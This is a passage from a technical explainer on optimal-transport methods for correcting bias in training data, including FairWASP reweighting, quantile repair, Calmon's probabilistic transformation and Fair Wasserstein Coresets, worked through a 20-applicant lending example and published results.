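| 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 0.70 |

Each further move within a group adds more distance than the one before, so dividing the moves evenly between the two groups keeps the total distance smallest.

The outer search uses the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a few trial targets and repeatedly replaces the worst one, comparing them only by their W1. The search has to find only one number per outcome. The distances between records don't depend on the target, so FairWASP-PW computes them once and each new target takes little extra time.

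This search may miss the best target. The weights that satisfy pairwise parity don't form a convex set, so mixing two acceptable weightings can give an unacceptable one. W1 could therefore have several valleys as the target varies, and Nelder–Mead might settle in the wrong one. Fixing each group's total weight makes the constraint linear, which removes the problem for fractional weights. W1 then has a single valley, as in the table.

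### Whether whole-number weights are optimal

Any training procedure can use whole-number weights, because applying them only means deleting and duplicating records. Fractional weights require either a procedure that accepts them or random resampling, which adds noise. Xiong and colleagues state that the best whole-number weights are as good as the best fractional ones.

Their proof shows that, at the optimal dual variables, all of each record's mass goes to one destination. Every entry in the plan is therefore 0 or 1, so the weights, which are the column sums, are whole numbers. These weights are optimal even when fractional weights are allowed.

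The proof assumes that, at the optimal prices, no record has two destinations tied for the lowest cost. Xiong and colleagues consider this a mild condition. They argue that ties occur for only a vanishingly small share of possible cost tables and that computer rounding errors would break them anyway.

The search chooses the multipliers to meet the constraint, so an argument that assumes they are random doesn't apply. As the multiplier for group B rises, refused applicants switch one at a time, at values of 2, 3, 4 and so on, and each switch raises the approval rate by a whole record. The required rate usually falls between two of the rates these switches produce. The optimal multiplier is then the value at which the rate jumps past the requirement, and at that value the record about to switch has a tie.

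This does not happen with the 20 applicants at ε = 0, because 0.4 of ten records is exactly four. Any price between 3 and 4 moves exactly two applicants in group B, without a tie. But at ε = 0.05, the tolerance used in the speed test, group B needs an approved weight of at least 3.81. The optimal price is then exactly 3, at which moving the applicant with score 6 and leaving them in place are equally good, and the optimal plan moves 81% of that record. This partial move and a similar one in group A lower W1 from 0.50, the minimum when only whole records can move, to 0.44.

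More generally, if there are no ties, every constraint with a nonzero dual variable must hold with equality. With a target of 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the upper limit on a group's approval rate is 0.42, or 21/50. Whole-number weights can meet this limit exactly only if the group's total weight is a multiple of 50. The lower limit is 8/21, which requires a multiple of 21. If the original data violate a constraint, at least one dual variable must be nonzero, since otherwise no record would move. So in nearly every case where the data need correcting, the theorem's condition holds only by numerical coincidence.

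### A case where whole numbers cost ten times as much

The loss from using whole-number weights can be large. Suppose six applicants all have the same score. Group A has two approved and one refused, and group B has one approved and two refused. The target is 1/2 and ε = 0.

With fractional weights, each group needs an approved weight of 1.5. Half a record's weight moves from approval to refusal in group A, and half moves the other way in group B. Moving one unit of weight costs 1, so the total cost is 1 and W1 is 1/6.

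With whole-number weights, a group can have equal approved and refused weight only if its total is even. Both groups have a total of 3, so at least one record's weight has to change group, at a ground cost of 10. Moving one approved record from A to B is enough, since it leaves one approved and one refused in A and two of each in B. W1 is then 10/6, ten times the fractional minimum. If the ground cost of changing group were 100, W1 would be 100 times the minimum, and if changing group were forbidden, no whole-number weights would satisfy the constraint.

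The only optimal multiplier here is 1 in each group, with opposite signs. At that value, staying and moving are tied for both approved applicants in group A. At any lower value neither moves, and at any higher value both do. Rounding errors break the tie, as Xiong and colleagues expect, but they leave group A with an approval rate of either 2/3 or 0. The weights are whole numbers in both cases, but they violate parity.

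This may also explain some of the small violations that Xiong and colleagues found in FairWASP's answers, although the stopping tolerance could also have caused them. One record that goes the wrong way hardly changes a group's approval rate in a dataset of several thousand records.

### Why the loss is small in large datasets

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, called a basic solution. The plan must satisfy n conditions on its rows. If k fairness constraints are also binding, meaning they hold exactly, a basic solution has at most n + k nonzero entries. Each of the n rows needs at least one, which leaves at most k extra entries. So at most k records can have their mass split between destinations, and each of the others sends all its mass to one destination. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation*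 (2016) uses the same count in a more general setting.

With two groups and two outcomes, at most one limit per group can bind, so a basic solution splits at most two records, however large the dataset is. For the 20 applicants at ε = 0.05, the two split records are the approved 9 in group A and the refused 6 in group B.

The general result behind this is the Shapley–Folkman theorem. Suppose each of n people picks from a list of options, and their picks add up to a total made of d numbers. Any total they can reach by mixing options can also be reached with at most d of them mixing. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) reviews the consequences for optimisation. The gap between a problem with all-or-nothing choices and the lower bound from its Lagrangian dual is limited by an amount that depends on the number of constraints but not on n. The total movement a correction requires usually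 grows with the dataset, so the gap shrinks as a share of that total.

To get whole-number weights from a basic solution, a team can move all of each split record instead of part of it. This moves the group's approval rate from the binding limit into the permitted range by less than one record's weight. It works if the range is at least one record wide. With a target of 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the range runs from 0.381 to 0.42, so any group of 26 or more is large enough if its total weight stays fixed. The lender's ground cost is at most 10 for any move within a group, so completing two moves adds at most 20/n to W1, which is 0.0016 for 12,800 records.

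Exact parity can still force a record to change group, but this also matters less as the data grow. With 1,001 copies of the six applicants, each group has 3,003 records. The best fractional weights move the data by a total of 1,001. Whole-number weights again have to move one record between groups, which raises the total to 1,010. That is 0.9% more than with fractional weights, whereas for a single copy the total was ten times as large.

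The limit on split records applies only to basic solutions, and a dataset with many ties has other optimal solutions. With the 1,001 copies, a plan could move a quarter of every approved record in group A. It would move the data no farther in total than the best basic solution, but it would split 2,002 records in that group instead of one. Interior-point solvers can return plans like this. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to turn every inequality that already holds with equality into an equation, solve again, and repeat until only a basic solution is left. The paper also proves that its randomised method reaches a basic solution in a single step with probability 1.

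The loss stays small when there are many records per constraint, which a large dataset doesn't guarantee. If a team requires parity within each of 50 strata, with two groups in each, up to 100 constraints can bind and up to 100 records can be split. In a stratum where one group has only a dozen people, the permitted range may not contain a whole number. The team would then have to keep the fractional weights, widen the tolerance or merge some strata.

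## Changing or replacing records instead of weighting them

Weights can move mass only to existing records. For group B's refused applicant with score 7, the nearest approved record has score 8 and is a distance of 2 away. A team that may alter records can instead change that applicant's outcome to approved and keep the score at 7, a distance of 1. Reversing two outcomes in each group brings both approval rates to 0.4 with a W1 of 4/20 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the least-distance weights.

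The drawback of the lower figure is that reversing the refusal of the applicant with score 0 also gives a figure of 1. W1 is therefore no longer lower for borderline cases, and the team needs another rule for choosing whose outcome to reverse.

W1 is also the only earlier measure that remains informative when records change. If a correction adds 0.01 points to every score, the original and corrected datasets may have no records in common. The total variation distance is then 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, while W1 is 0.01.

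### Repair in one dimension

Repair changes people's features but not their recorded outcomes. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues proposed a version that preserves each person's rank within their group and gives the same new value to people who hold the same rank in different groups. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues justified the method statistically and extended it to several features at once.

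Let $F_d(x)$ be the share of group d with a value of at most x, and let the quantile function $F_d^{-1}(t)$ give the value at which that share reaches t. If the groups make up shares $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ of the dataset, the common distribution has the quantile function

$$F_*^{-1}(t) = \pi_A F_A^{-1}(t) + \pi_B F_B^{-1}(t),$$

and a person in group d with value x receives the new value $F_*^{-1}(F_d(x))$.

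For example, suppose five of the lender's applicants in group A have scores of 4, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and five in group B have scores of 0, 1, 5, 7 and 9. With the cut-off at 8, the approval rates are still 0.6 and 0.2. The groups are equal in size, so each new score is the plain average of the two old ones.

| Rank within group | A's score and outcome | B's score and outcome | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
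| 1 | 4, refused | 0, refused | 2 |
| 2 | 7, refused | 1, refused | 4 |
| 3 | 9, approved | 5, refused | 7 |
| 4 | 11, approved | 7, refused | 9 |
| 5 | 13, approved | 9, approved | 11 |

A person's repaired score gives no information about their group, so any model that uses only these scores must approve both groups at the same rate. A cut-off of 8 now approves two people in each group. The resulting decisions differ from the recorded ones in two of the ten cases, the fewest possible if approval rates are to be equal and the total number of approvals is to stay the same.

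The common distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the two groups, meaning the distribution ν that minimises

$$\pi_A W_2^2(\mu_A, \nu) + \pi_B W_2^2(\mu_B, \nu).$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the groups' feature distributions, and $W_2^2$ is the smallest mean squared distance over all ways of transporting one distribution onto the other. Minimizing plain distance would move only the smaller group. Minimizing squared distance moves both, though a minority with 10% of the records still moves 90% of the distance between the groups.

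If mass may not cross between groups, this sum is also the squared distance from the original dataset to the repaired one. The barycenter is therefore also a least-distance correction, but it meets a stricter condition than equal outcome rates in the data. It moves each of the 20 applicants' scores by two points, so W1 is 2.0, four times the distance of the least-distance weights. Del Barrio and colleagues had used the Wasserstein distance in pre-processing five years before Xiong and colleagues presented it as new there in 2023. FairWASP's contribution was to use the distance to choose weights.

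### Repairing applicants as well as training data

A model trained on repaired scores gives equal approval rates only if the lender repairs new applicants' scores in the same way. If the lender learns the cut-off of 8 from the repaired table but applies it to the ten unrepaired scores, it approves three people in group A and one in group B, as before.

The holder of a dataset can publish repaired records, but whoever uses a model trained on them must also repair each applicant's record, which requires knowing the applicant's group. This weakens the main argument for correcting data instead of models.

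### The limit on lost accuracy

Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory*, the conference version of this work, give a limit on the accuracy that repair can cost. Let R(X, D) be the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the original features and the group, and R(X̃) the lowest with the repaired features alone. Then

$$R(\tilde X) - R(X,D) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2}\,K\left(\sum_{d} \pi_d\, W_2^2(\mu_d,\nu)\right)^{1/2}.$$

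The bound assumes that an optimal transport map moves each group's features to the common distribution ν, and that within each group the probability of a favourable outcome, $P(Y=1 \mid X=x, D=d)$, is Lipschitz in x with constant at most K. The barycenter minimises the right-hand side of the bound, which is the formal reason for choosing it.

The proof needs another assumption that the theorem omits. It takes the best rule for the original data, which may treat the groups differently, and applies it to the repaired features. A classifier that uses only the repaired features can't apply such a rule, because group membership isn't one of its inputs.

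Suppose both groups have the same scores, and a lender approved everyone in A and nobody in B. Repair then moves nothing, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero. A classifier that knows the group makes no errors, while one that sees only the scores is wrong half the time if the groups are equal in size, so the true loss is 0.5 and the bound fails. The bound holds if the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both groups, as it does when a lender applies a single cut-off to both.

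Even then, the limit on the increase in the error rate can be too loose to use. In the five-score example, the scores move by a root mean square of √5, or about 2.24 points. The probability of approval rises from 0 at a score of 7 to 1 at a score of 9, so K is at least 0.5 and the limit is at least 3.16. The actual increase is 0.2. For the limit to be 0.1 or less, K could not exceed 0.016. The probability of approval could then rise by only about 21 percentage points between scores of 0 and 13, so the score would barely predict approval.

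(The factor √2 is unnecessary. The proof reaches 2K times the average distance moved, and an average distance never exceeds the root mean square. In the example this gives a limit of 2.2, which is still useless.)

### Several features and groups of unequal size

Records with more than one feature have no single ranking, so del Barrio and colleagues compute the optimal transport plan between the groups. Wherever the plan moves mass from a record in one group to a record in the other, they place a repaired point at the average of the two records, weighted by the groups' shares.

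When the groups differ in size, some records have several partners. Suppose group A has one applicant, with score 10, and group B has two, with scores 0 and 4. The applicant in A sends half of the mass to each applicant in B, and the repaired points are 3.33 and 6. There are two ways to proceed:

- **One new value per record.** The applicant in A receives the average of the two points, 4.67, while those in B receive 3.33 and 6. The groups still have different scores.
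- **Split records.** The applicant in A becomes two half-weight records, at 3.33 and 6. The groups now match exactly.

Splitting a record guarantees parity, but it gives one person two sets of features, and a model's output may be approval for one set and refusal for the other. Somebody would then have to choose between the two results, at random or by some other method.

Feldman and colleagues instead repair each feature separately, which can leave differences in how features combine. Suppose income and savings each have the same distribution in both groups, but they rise together in group A, while in group B one rises as the other falls. Separate repair changes nothing, but a model that approves people with both high income and high savings will favour group A.

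Del Barrio and colleagues compared the three versions on Adult, a set of American census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained two models on 27,325 records to predict high income from age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They then repaired the 2,500 test records and ran the same models on them. The ratio in the table is the rate at which a model predicts high income for women, divided by the rate for men.

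| Model | Repair of the test records | Ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.50 | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% |
| Logistic regression | One new value per record | 0.94 | 21.8% |
| Logistic regression | Split records | 1.00 | 20.8% |
| Random forest | None | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Random forest | Each feature separately | 1.09 | 21.5% |
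| Random forest | One new value per record | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| Random forest | Split records | 1.00 | 20.5% |

Splitting records gives the lowest error of the three repairs for both models. It barely raises logistic regression's error, but it removes nearly all of the random forest's advantage.

Neither model was trained on repaired data, so the experiment tests repair as a step applied to the inputs of an already trained model, not as pre-processing. A forest trained on repaired records might do better, since it could learn how those records relate to income.

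### Partial repair and the worst classifier

Total repair may reduce accuracy more than a team will accept. Feldman and colleagues therefore allow a partial version, which moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its repaired position. At λ = 0.5, a group A applicant's score of 9 moves to 8 instead of 7.

To see how much protection this gives, consider the classifier with the largest gap in approval rates between the groups. For features X, this largest gap is the total variation distance between the groups:

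$$\max_g \big|P(g(X)=1 \mid A) - P(g(X)=1 \mid B)\big| = TV(\mu_A,\mu_B).$$

Del Barrio and colleagues prove the equivalent statement that the best method of guessing someone's group from X has an error rate, averaged over the two groups, of ½(1 − TV). If a model approves a share a of the less favoured group, the ratio of approval rates is at least 1/(1 + TV/a), so a model that approves 20% of that group satisfies the 80% rule if TV is at most 0.05.

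Partial repair brings the groups closer together but doesn't necessarily make them overlap. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other's between 10 and 11. At λ = 0.9, the lower ends of the two ranges are still one point apart. Because each range is one point wide, they touch without overlapping, and a classifier can still identify everyone's group. Del Barrio and colleagues use a similar example to argue against partial repair.

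In the five-score example, partial repair makes the groups easier to tell apart. The two groups originally share the scores 7 and 9, so TV is 0.6. At λ = 0.9, group A has scores of 2.2, 4.3, 7.2, 9.2 and 11.2, and group B has 1.8, 3.7, 6.8, 8.8 and 10.8. The groups no longer share any scores, so TV rises to 1.

Del Barrio and colleagues instead propose random repair, which gives each record its fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A share λ of each group then follows the same repaired distribution, so the groups differ only in the remaining 1 − λ. They use this to show that the TV between the groups is at most 1 − λ. More precisely, it equals 1 − λ times the original TV. The table compares the methods on the ten scores, with random repair averaged over its random draws.

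| Repair | W1 from the original | W1 between groups | TV between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 | 0.60 |
| Partial, λ = 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Random, λ = 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Total | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods move the data the same W1 distance and leave the groups the same W1 distance apart. For a model with a small Lipschitz constant L, both guarantee that the groups' average predictions differ by at most L × 0.44. The difference between the methods matters for models whose predictions can jump between neighbouring scores, such as decision trees.

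On Adult, logistic regression needed λ = 0.3 with random repair to meet del Barrio and colleagues' criterion for the 80% rule, with an error rate of 20.7%. With partial repair it needed λ = 0.55, with an error rate of 21.4%. The random forest needed λ = 0.5 with either method, and its error rate was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with partial repair. At higher values of λ, partial repair gave the forest the better ratio, contrary to what the worst case might suggest. But the forest had trained on unrepaired records, so it could not learn the small differences that partial repair leaves behind.

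An obvious drawback of random repair is that it can leave an individual's outcome to chance. With λ = 0.9 and a cut-off of 8, an applicant in group B with score 7 has a 90% chance of moving to 9 and being approved, and a 10% chance of staying at 7 and being refused. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) argues that lenders would not be permitted to use the method, because they may not use the protected attribute in training or prediction and may not introduce randomness into the input data. The objection about the protected attribute applies equally to total and partial repair.

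*Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) addresses the first problem with a repair that doesn't depend on each person's group. The partial version of this repair also limits the total variation distance between the repaired groups.

### Applicants who arrive after the repair

A transport plan gives destinations only for the records used to compute it. Adding each new applicant to the data and solving the problem again would take a lot of computation and could change the repaired values of earlier applicants.

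*A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends a fitted repair to new records. With a single score, this can be done by interpolating between repaired scores. In group B, the repair moved 1 to 4 and 5 to 7, so linear interpolation would move a new applicant's score of 3 to 5.5. This preserves the order of applicants within the group.

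With several features, De-Diego and colleagues use cyclical monotonicity in place of order. A repair has this property if no group of people could reduce the total squared distance moved by exchanging destinations. Their method first extends the repair to nearly the whole feature space by dividing it into regions and giving every point in a region the same destination. It then smooths the jumps between regions without changing the original records' destinations. They compute the first step with a variant of the auction algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, and the second with stochastic subgradient descent.

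This also makes cross-validation fairer, because one can fit the repair on the training records alone and then apply it to the held-out records. De-Diego and colleagues assume that new applicants come from the same distribution as the old ones. If group B's scores rise over time, an old repair will keep raising them by the old amounts.

### A limit for each person

All of these distances are averages, so they can be small even when one person's record changes a lot. In a dataset of n records, a single record can move a distance of n·W1 if the others don't move. With 12,800 records and a W1 of 0.01, that is 128 units.

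Calmon and colleagues' 2017 method limits the change to each individual. It computes a table of probabilities Q, which says how likely a person with features x, outcome y and group d is to receive new features x̂ and a new outcome ŷ. The method chooses Q to keep the overall distribution close to the original, by a measure such as total variation, while the outcome rates meet the fairness constraint. It also requires, for every combination of x, y and d,

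$$\sum_{\hat x,\hat y} Q(\hat x,\hat y \mid x,y,d)\;\delta\big((x,y),(\hat x,\hat y)\big) \;\le\; c_{d,x,y},$$

where δ is the penalty for a change and c is the limit for people of that kind.

If the penalty is also the ground cost and every limit is at most c, then W1 is at most c because Q describes a transport plan, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The limit applies to the expected penalty, so it can allow a large change if that change is unlikely enough. With a limit of 3, an applicant could have a one-in-three chance of a change with penalty 9. Calmon and colleagues address this by using very high penalties. With a penalty of 10,000 and a limit of 1, the probability of the change can be at most one in 10,000.

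A single limit for everyone can spread the changes to clear cases as well as borderline ones. Suppose the lender's team may reverse outcomes at a penalty of 1 and wants both approval rates to be 0.4. The lowest common limit that allows this is 1/3, with each of the six approved applicants in group A given a one-in-three chance of having their outcome changed to a refusal. The approved applicant at 13 then faces the same risk as the one at 8. Raising the limit for borderline applicants and lowering it for the others avoids this, but it deliberately treats people unequally.

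The table also restricts the method to data with few categories. The lender has 14 possible scores and two outcomes, or 28 combinations, so Q has 2 × 28² = 1,568 entries. Each additional yes-or-no feature quadruples the number of entries.

### Artificial records

*Fair Wasserstein Coresets* replaces the whole dataset with a coreset, a small weighted set of records that stands in for it. The method first fixes the group and outcome of each artificial record, in roughly the original proportions, then alternates between two steps:

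1. With the artificial records in place, find the cheapest transport plan from the original data that satisfies the fairness constraint. This is the FairWASP problem with new destinations.
2. With the plan in place, move each artificial record to the centre of the mass it receives. The centre is the mean if the ground cost is squared distance and the median of each feature if it is the sum of absolute differences.

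Neither step can increase the transport cost, and the process stops when the records no longer move.

Suppose the lender wants four artificial records, one for each combination of group and outcome, with approval rates of exactly 0.4. Each starts at the median score of its combination. (With an even number of scores, the table uses the midpoint of the middle two.)

| Artificial record | Starting score | Original scores it receives | New score | Mass in original records |
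|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 10.5 | 10 to 13 | 11.5 | 4 |
| A, refused | 5.5 | 4 to 9 | 6.5 | 6 |
| B, approved | 8.5 | 6 to 9 | 7.5 | 4 |
| B, refused | 3.5 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 6 |

Moving the records to their new scores lowers W1 from 1.7 to 1.5. The next plan sends the mass to the same places, so the process stops. Without the fairness constraint, it would stop at 1.4, so the correction adds only 0.1 and the rest of the distance comes from summarising 20 people with four records. Measuring how much a coreset's fairness constraint changes the data therefore also requires the distance without the constraint.

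Without the constraint, each original record sends its mass to the nearest artificial one. The two steps then become Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method for k-means clustering, or its k-medians version if the ground cost uses absolute differences. The only difference is that group and outcome stay fixed. Like k-means, the method can stop at an arrangement that neither step alone can improve but that is not the best overall.

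Averaging can also produce records that could not describe a real person. If employment is coded as 0 or 1, the average of several people may be 0.4. The paper acknowledges that artificial records can fall where there are no data, and it offers a variant that picks each artificial record's features from those of existing records.

### Distances from the original data

An appendix compares the coresets with seven other ways of summarising data, including k-means, random subsampling and clustering methods designed for fairness. The experiments used Adult, 1,000 German credit decisions, crime rates for about 2,000 American communities, and a survey of drug use with 1,885 respondents. They tested three coreset sizes on each dataset. The table gives the average W1 distance from the original data over ten runs. For the fair coresets, it reports the best result from three tolerances. Distances are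 comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and coreset size | Fair coreset | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0.5% | 5.57 million | 12.96 million |
| Adult, 2% | 2.70 million | 7.96 million |
| German credit, 5% | 0.40 million | 0.41 million |
| German credit, 20% | 0.47 million | 0.23 million |
| Crime, 5% | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Crime, 20% | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Drug use, 5% | 3.23 | 3.94 |
| Drug use, 20% | 3.25 | 3.62 |

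With the middle sizes included, in 10 of 12 cases the fair coresets had the smallest Wasserstein distance to the original data. Both exceptions were on the German credit data, and the paper attributes them to that dataset's many discrete features, which make good positions hard to find. The competing methods do not minimise this distance, so the result is less surprising than it looks, but the fair coresets also meet a fairness constraint.

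The search often seems to stop short of the best coreset, judging by some of the results. On the crime data with ε = 0.01, the distance rose from 1.65 to 1.76 and then to 1.89 as the coreset doubled in size twice. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* attributes such increases to the fairness constraint, but even with that constraint, the lowest possible distance can't increase when the size doubles. The larger coreset can include each record of the smaller one twice, at half its weight, which leaves both the distance and the outcome rates unchanged.

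### Models trained on the coresets

The same experiments trained a small neural network on each summary. The table shows the results for the crime data. Disparity is the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training data | Disparity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
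| Fair coreset, ε = 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Fair coreset, ε = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| k-means | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Random subsample | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The paper reports that fair coresets reduced disparity by an average of 53% across all four datasets, relative to competing methods. The advantage shrank to 18% when Kamiran and Calders's correction was also applied to the competing methods' summaries. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting the outcome rates, which the simple weight formula also does.

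A low disparity can mislead when a model has learned nothing. On the German credit data, the network trained on the k-means summary had a disparity of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.51 because it made the same prediction for everyone. Networks trained on other summaries of the Adult and German credit data sometimes failed in the same way, so their results varied widely between runs.

Adding artificial records to the original data, instead of replacing it, had little effect on disparity, which fell from 0.45 to 0.43 on the crime data and rose from 0.18 to at least 0.19 on the drug data. Presumably the network still learned from the original records, which contained the disparity that the artificial ones lacked.

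### An early test with language models

*Fair Wasserstein Coresets* also tested coresets as prompt examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. The researchers turned 200 Adult records into sentences and asked each model whether the person earned more than $50,000. The prompts contained either no examples, 16 examples balanced by sex, or a 16-record coreset with a weight beside each example.

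| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 disparity | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 0.42 | 53.6% | 0.04 |
| 16 balanced | 74.4% | 0.33 | 58.0% | 0.02 |
| 16 from a coreset | 65.2% | 0.27 | 55.0% | 0.01 |

For GPT-4, the balanced examples reduced the disparity by 0.09 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The coreset reduced the disparity by another 0.06 but lowered accuracy by nine more points. GPT-3.5's accuracy was close to chance throughout, so its low disparity is weak evidence of fairness.

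Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the researchers chose test records in which the high-income rates of men and women differed by 0.5. If there were equal numbers of men and women, reducing the disparity to 0.27 meant giving wrong answers for at least 11.5% of the people. With the coreset, GPT-4 gave wrong answers for 34.8% of them.

The guarantee about later models doesn't cover this use of a coreset, because GPT-4 was already trained and only received 16 examples in its prompt. The number was small because prompt length was limited, but current models accept far longer prompts. A new test could include hundreds of records and compare weighted coresets with balanced examples at the same accuracy.

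## Deciding how much movement to accept

FairWASP finds the weights that meet a given fairness tolerance with the smallest W1, but it sets no upper limit on that W1. For the 20 applicants, exact parity requires a W1 of 0.5. If every approved applicant had scored five points more, it would require 1.5, and FairWASP would still return weights. With L = 0.1, the limit on a later model's extra loss would then be 0.30, which is too loose to be useful.

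A team that needs a ceiling can reverse the problem. It fixes the largest W1 it will accept, δ, and looks for the fairest weights within that distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \big|\,P_\theta(Y=1\mid A) - P_\theta(Y=1\mid B)\,\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1 \le \delta.$$

The problem is still a linear program if the team also fixes each group's total weight. The team can use the guarantee about later models to set the ceiling. Suppose it will accept 0.05 of extra loss and trusts L = 0.1. Then the ceiling is δ = 0.05/(2 × 0.1) = 0.25. Within that distance, fractional weights can narrow the lender's gap in approval rates from 0.4 to 0.17, while deleting and duplicating whole records narrows it only to 0.20.

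The right version depends on which requirement the team can't negotiate. If a regulator has set the fairness tolerance, the team has to minimise the distance and accept however far the data still moves. If other people rely on the dataset to describe real applicants, capping the distance is safer, though it may leave a fairness gap that somebody has to justify.

### The trade-off for the 20 applicants

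Both versions trace the same curve, so it makes sense to solve the problem for several tolerances and look at the whole curve before choosing a point. Here are three points for the lender, with the tolerance set on the gap in approval rates.

| Records moved in each group | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |

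Removing the first half of the gap adds 0.20 to W1, and removing the second half adds another 0.30, because the nearest records move first. The curve is straight between the rows, so each percentage point removed adds 0.010 to W1 until the gap reaches 0.2, and 0.015 after that. With fixed group totals, the curve can only get steeper as the tolerance tightens, which is a general property of linear programs.

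The Lagrange multipliers that FairWASP computes while solving show roughly how much tightening ε would raise W1, without another run. At Xiong and colleagues' tolerance of ε = 0.05, the multiplier is 3 in each group, so shifting one more record's worth of weight would add 3 to the total transport distance. Tightening ε to 0.04 requires 0.037 more approved weight in group B and 0.040 less in group A. This predicts an increase of 3 × 0.077 = 0.23 in the total, or 0.0115 in W1 after dividing by 20. Solving the problem again at ε = 0.04 confirms the prediction, with W1 rising from 0.441 to 0.453.

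The prediction holds only until the next record starts to move. At a corner of the curve, the multiplier isn't unique. With one record moved in each group, any value from 2 to 3 is optimal, because a looser tolerance would reduce movement by 2 per record and a stricter one would increase it by 3.

The way the team defines its tolerance, ε, also affects which records move as the tolerance tightens. Xiong and colleagues define it using the ratio between each group's rate and a target. If the target is 0.4, group A's rate of 0.6 is within tolerance at ε = 0.5, but group B's rate of 0.2 is within tolerance only if ε is at least 1. As the team lowers ε from 1 to 0.5, only group B's records move.

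A sharp bend in the curve would suggest a stopping point. The lender's curve bends only mildly, so it shows the trade-off for each option but doesn't determine which one to choose.

### Distance to the sample and distance to the population

All these figures measure the distance to the lender's 20 records. A model will meet future applicants, and even an untouched sample lies some distance from the population it came from. If the ground cost is a distance, the triangle inequality gives

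$$W_1(\text{corrected},\text{population}) \le W_1(\text{corrected},\text{sample}) + W_1(\text{sample},\text{population}).$$

The team controls only the first term on the right. Proposition 5.5 in *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* puts a limit on the other one. With probability 1 − α, it is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}\right)^{1/d},$$

where n is the number of records and d the number of coordinates in each, counting group and outcome.

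The proof relies on a theorem by Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For three or more dimensions, and for distances x up to 1, their main term is

$$P\big(W_1(\text{sample},\text{population}) \ge x\big) \le C\,e^{-c\,n\,x^{d}},$$

with constants C and c, plus a term that is small if extreme values are rare enough. The appendix of *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* prints the exponent of x as 1/d instead of d. Taken literally, that would make the error shrink like $n^{-d}$, which is absurdly fast. The next line of the proof has the correct solution, so this looks like a misprint and the rate in the proposition stands. (In one dimension the true rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and the proposition's $n^{-1}$ would be wrong. But a record with a group, a feature and an outcome already has three coordinates.) The triangle inequality does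 rule out one option that the paper offers, a ground cost equal to squared distance, because that isn't a distance.

The rate $n^{-1/d}$ is very slow when records have many features. With d = 10 features, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many records. Fournier and Guillin explain this using a population spread evenly over a cube. If we divide the cube into as many small cubes as there are records, many of them will contain no record, and much of the population inside those empty cubes will be about half a small cube's width or more from the nearest record. With a million records in ten dimensions, each small cube is about a quarter as wide as the whole cube.

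This is less alarming in practice for two reasons. Group and outcome take only a few values, so they slow the convergence much less than continuous features do. More importantly, W1 covers every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 at once, including functions that nobody would compute. The error in the average of one particular function, such as the loss of a model chosen in advance, shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ however many features there are, so quadrupling the number of records halves the error.

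The same proposition also limits the relative difference between the corrected outcome rates and the population's overall rates to at most ε/ρ plus a term that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, where ρ is the population share of the rarer outcome. For a lender with ρ = 0.4, a tolerance of ε = 0.05 gives ε/ρ = 0.125. This limit is looser than necessary because the proof multiplies ε by the outcome's share in the sample, divides by its share in the population, and then replaces the sample share with 1. Without that replacement, the two shares would nearly cancel in a large sample, leaving a limit close to ε.

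### Comparing the correction with random halves

The constants C and c are rarely known, so the theorem doesn't give a usable number for a particular dataset. A simple substitute is to split the records at random into two halves, compute the W1 distance between them, and repeat this many times. Random halves of a random sample are independent samples, so any difference between them is due to chance. On average, the distance between the halves is at least as large as the distance from the full sample to the population, and about twice as large when there are few features.

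For the 20 applicants, the average can be calculated exactly. If each half has five applicants from each group, the halves are 2.2 apart on average, which suggests that the sample is about 1.1 from the population. The least-distance weights move the data 0.5 and preferential sampling moves them 0.6, both well below 1.1. Reweighing moves them 1.2, which is slightly above it.

The comparison becomes stricter as the data grow. If the lender had 12,800 applicants with the same pattern of scores, random halves of the data would be only about 0.08 apart, but exact parity would still require a W1 of 0.5, about six times that distance. With 20 records, the same correction was smaller than the distance between random halves.

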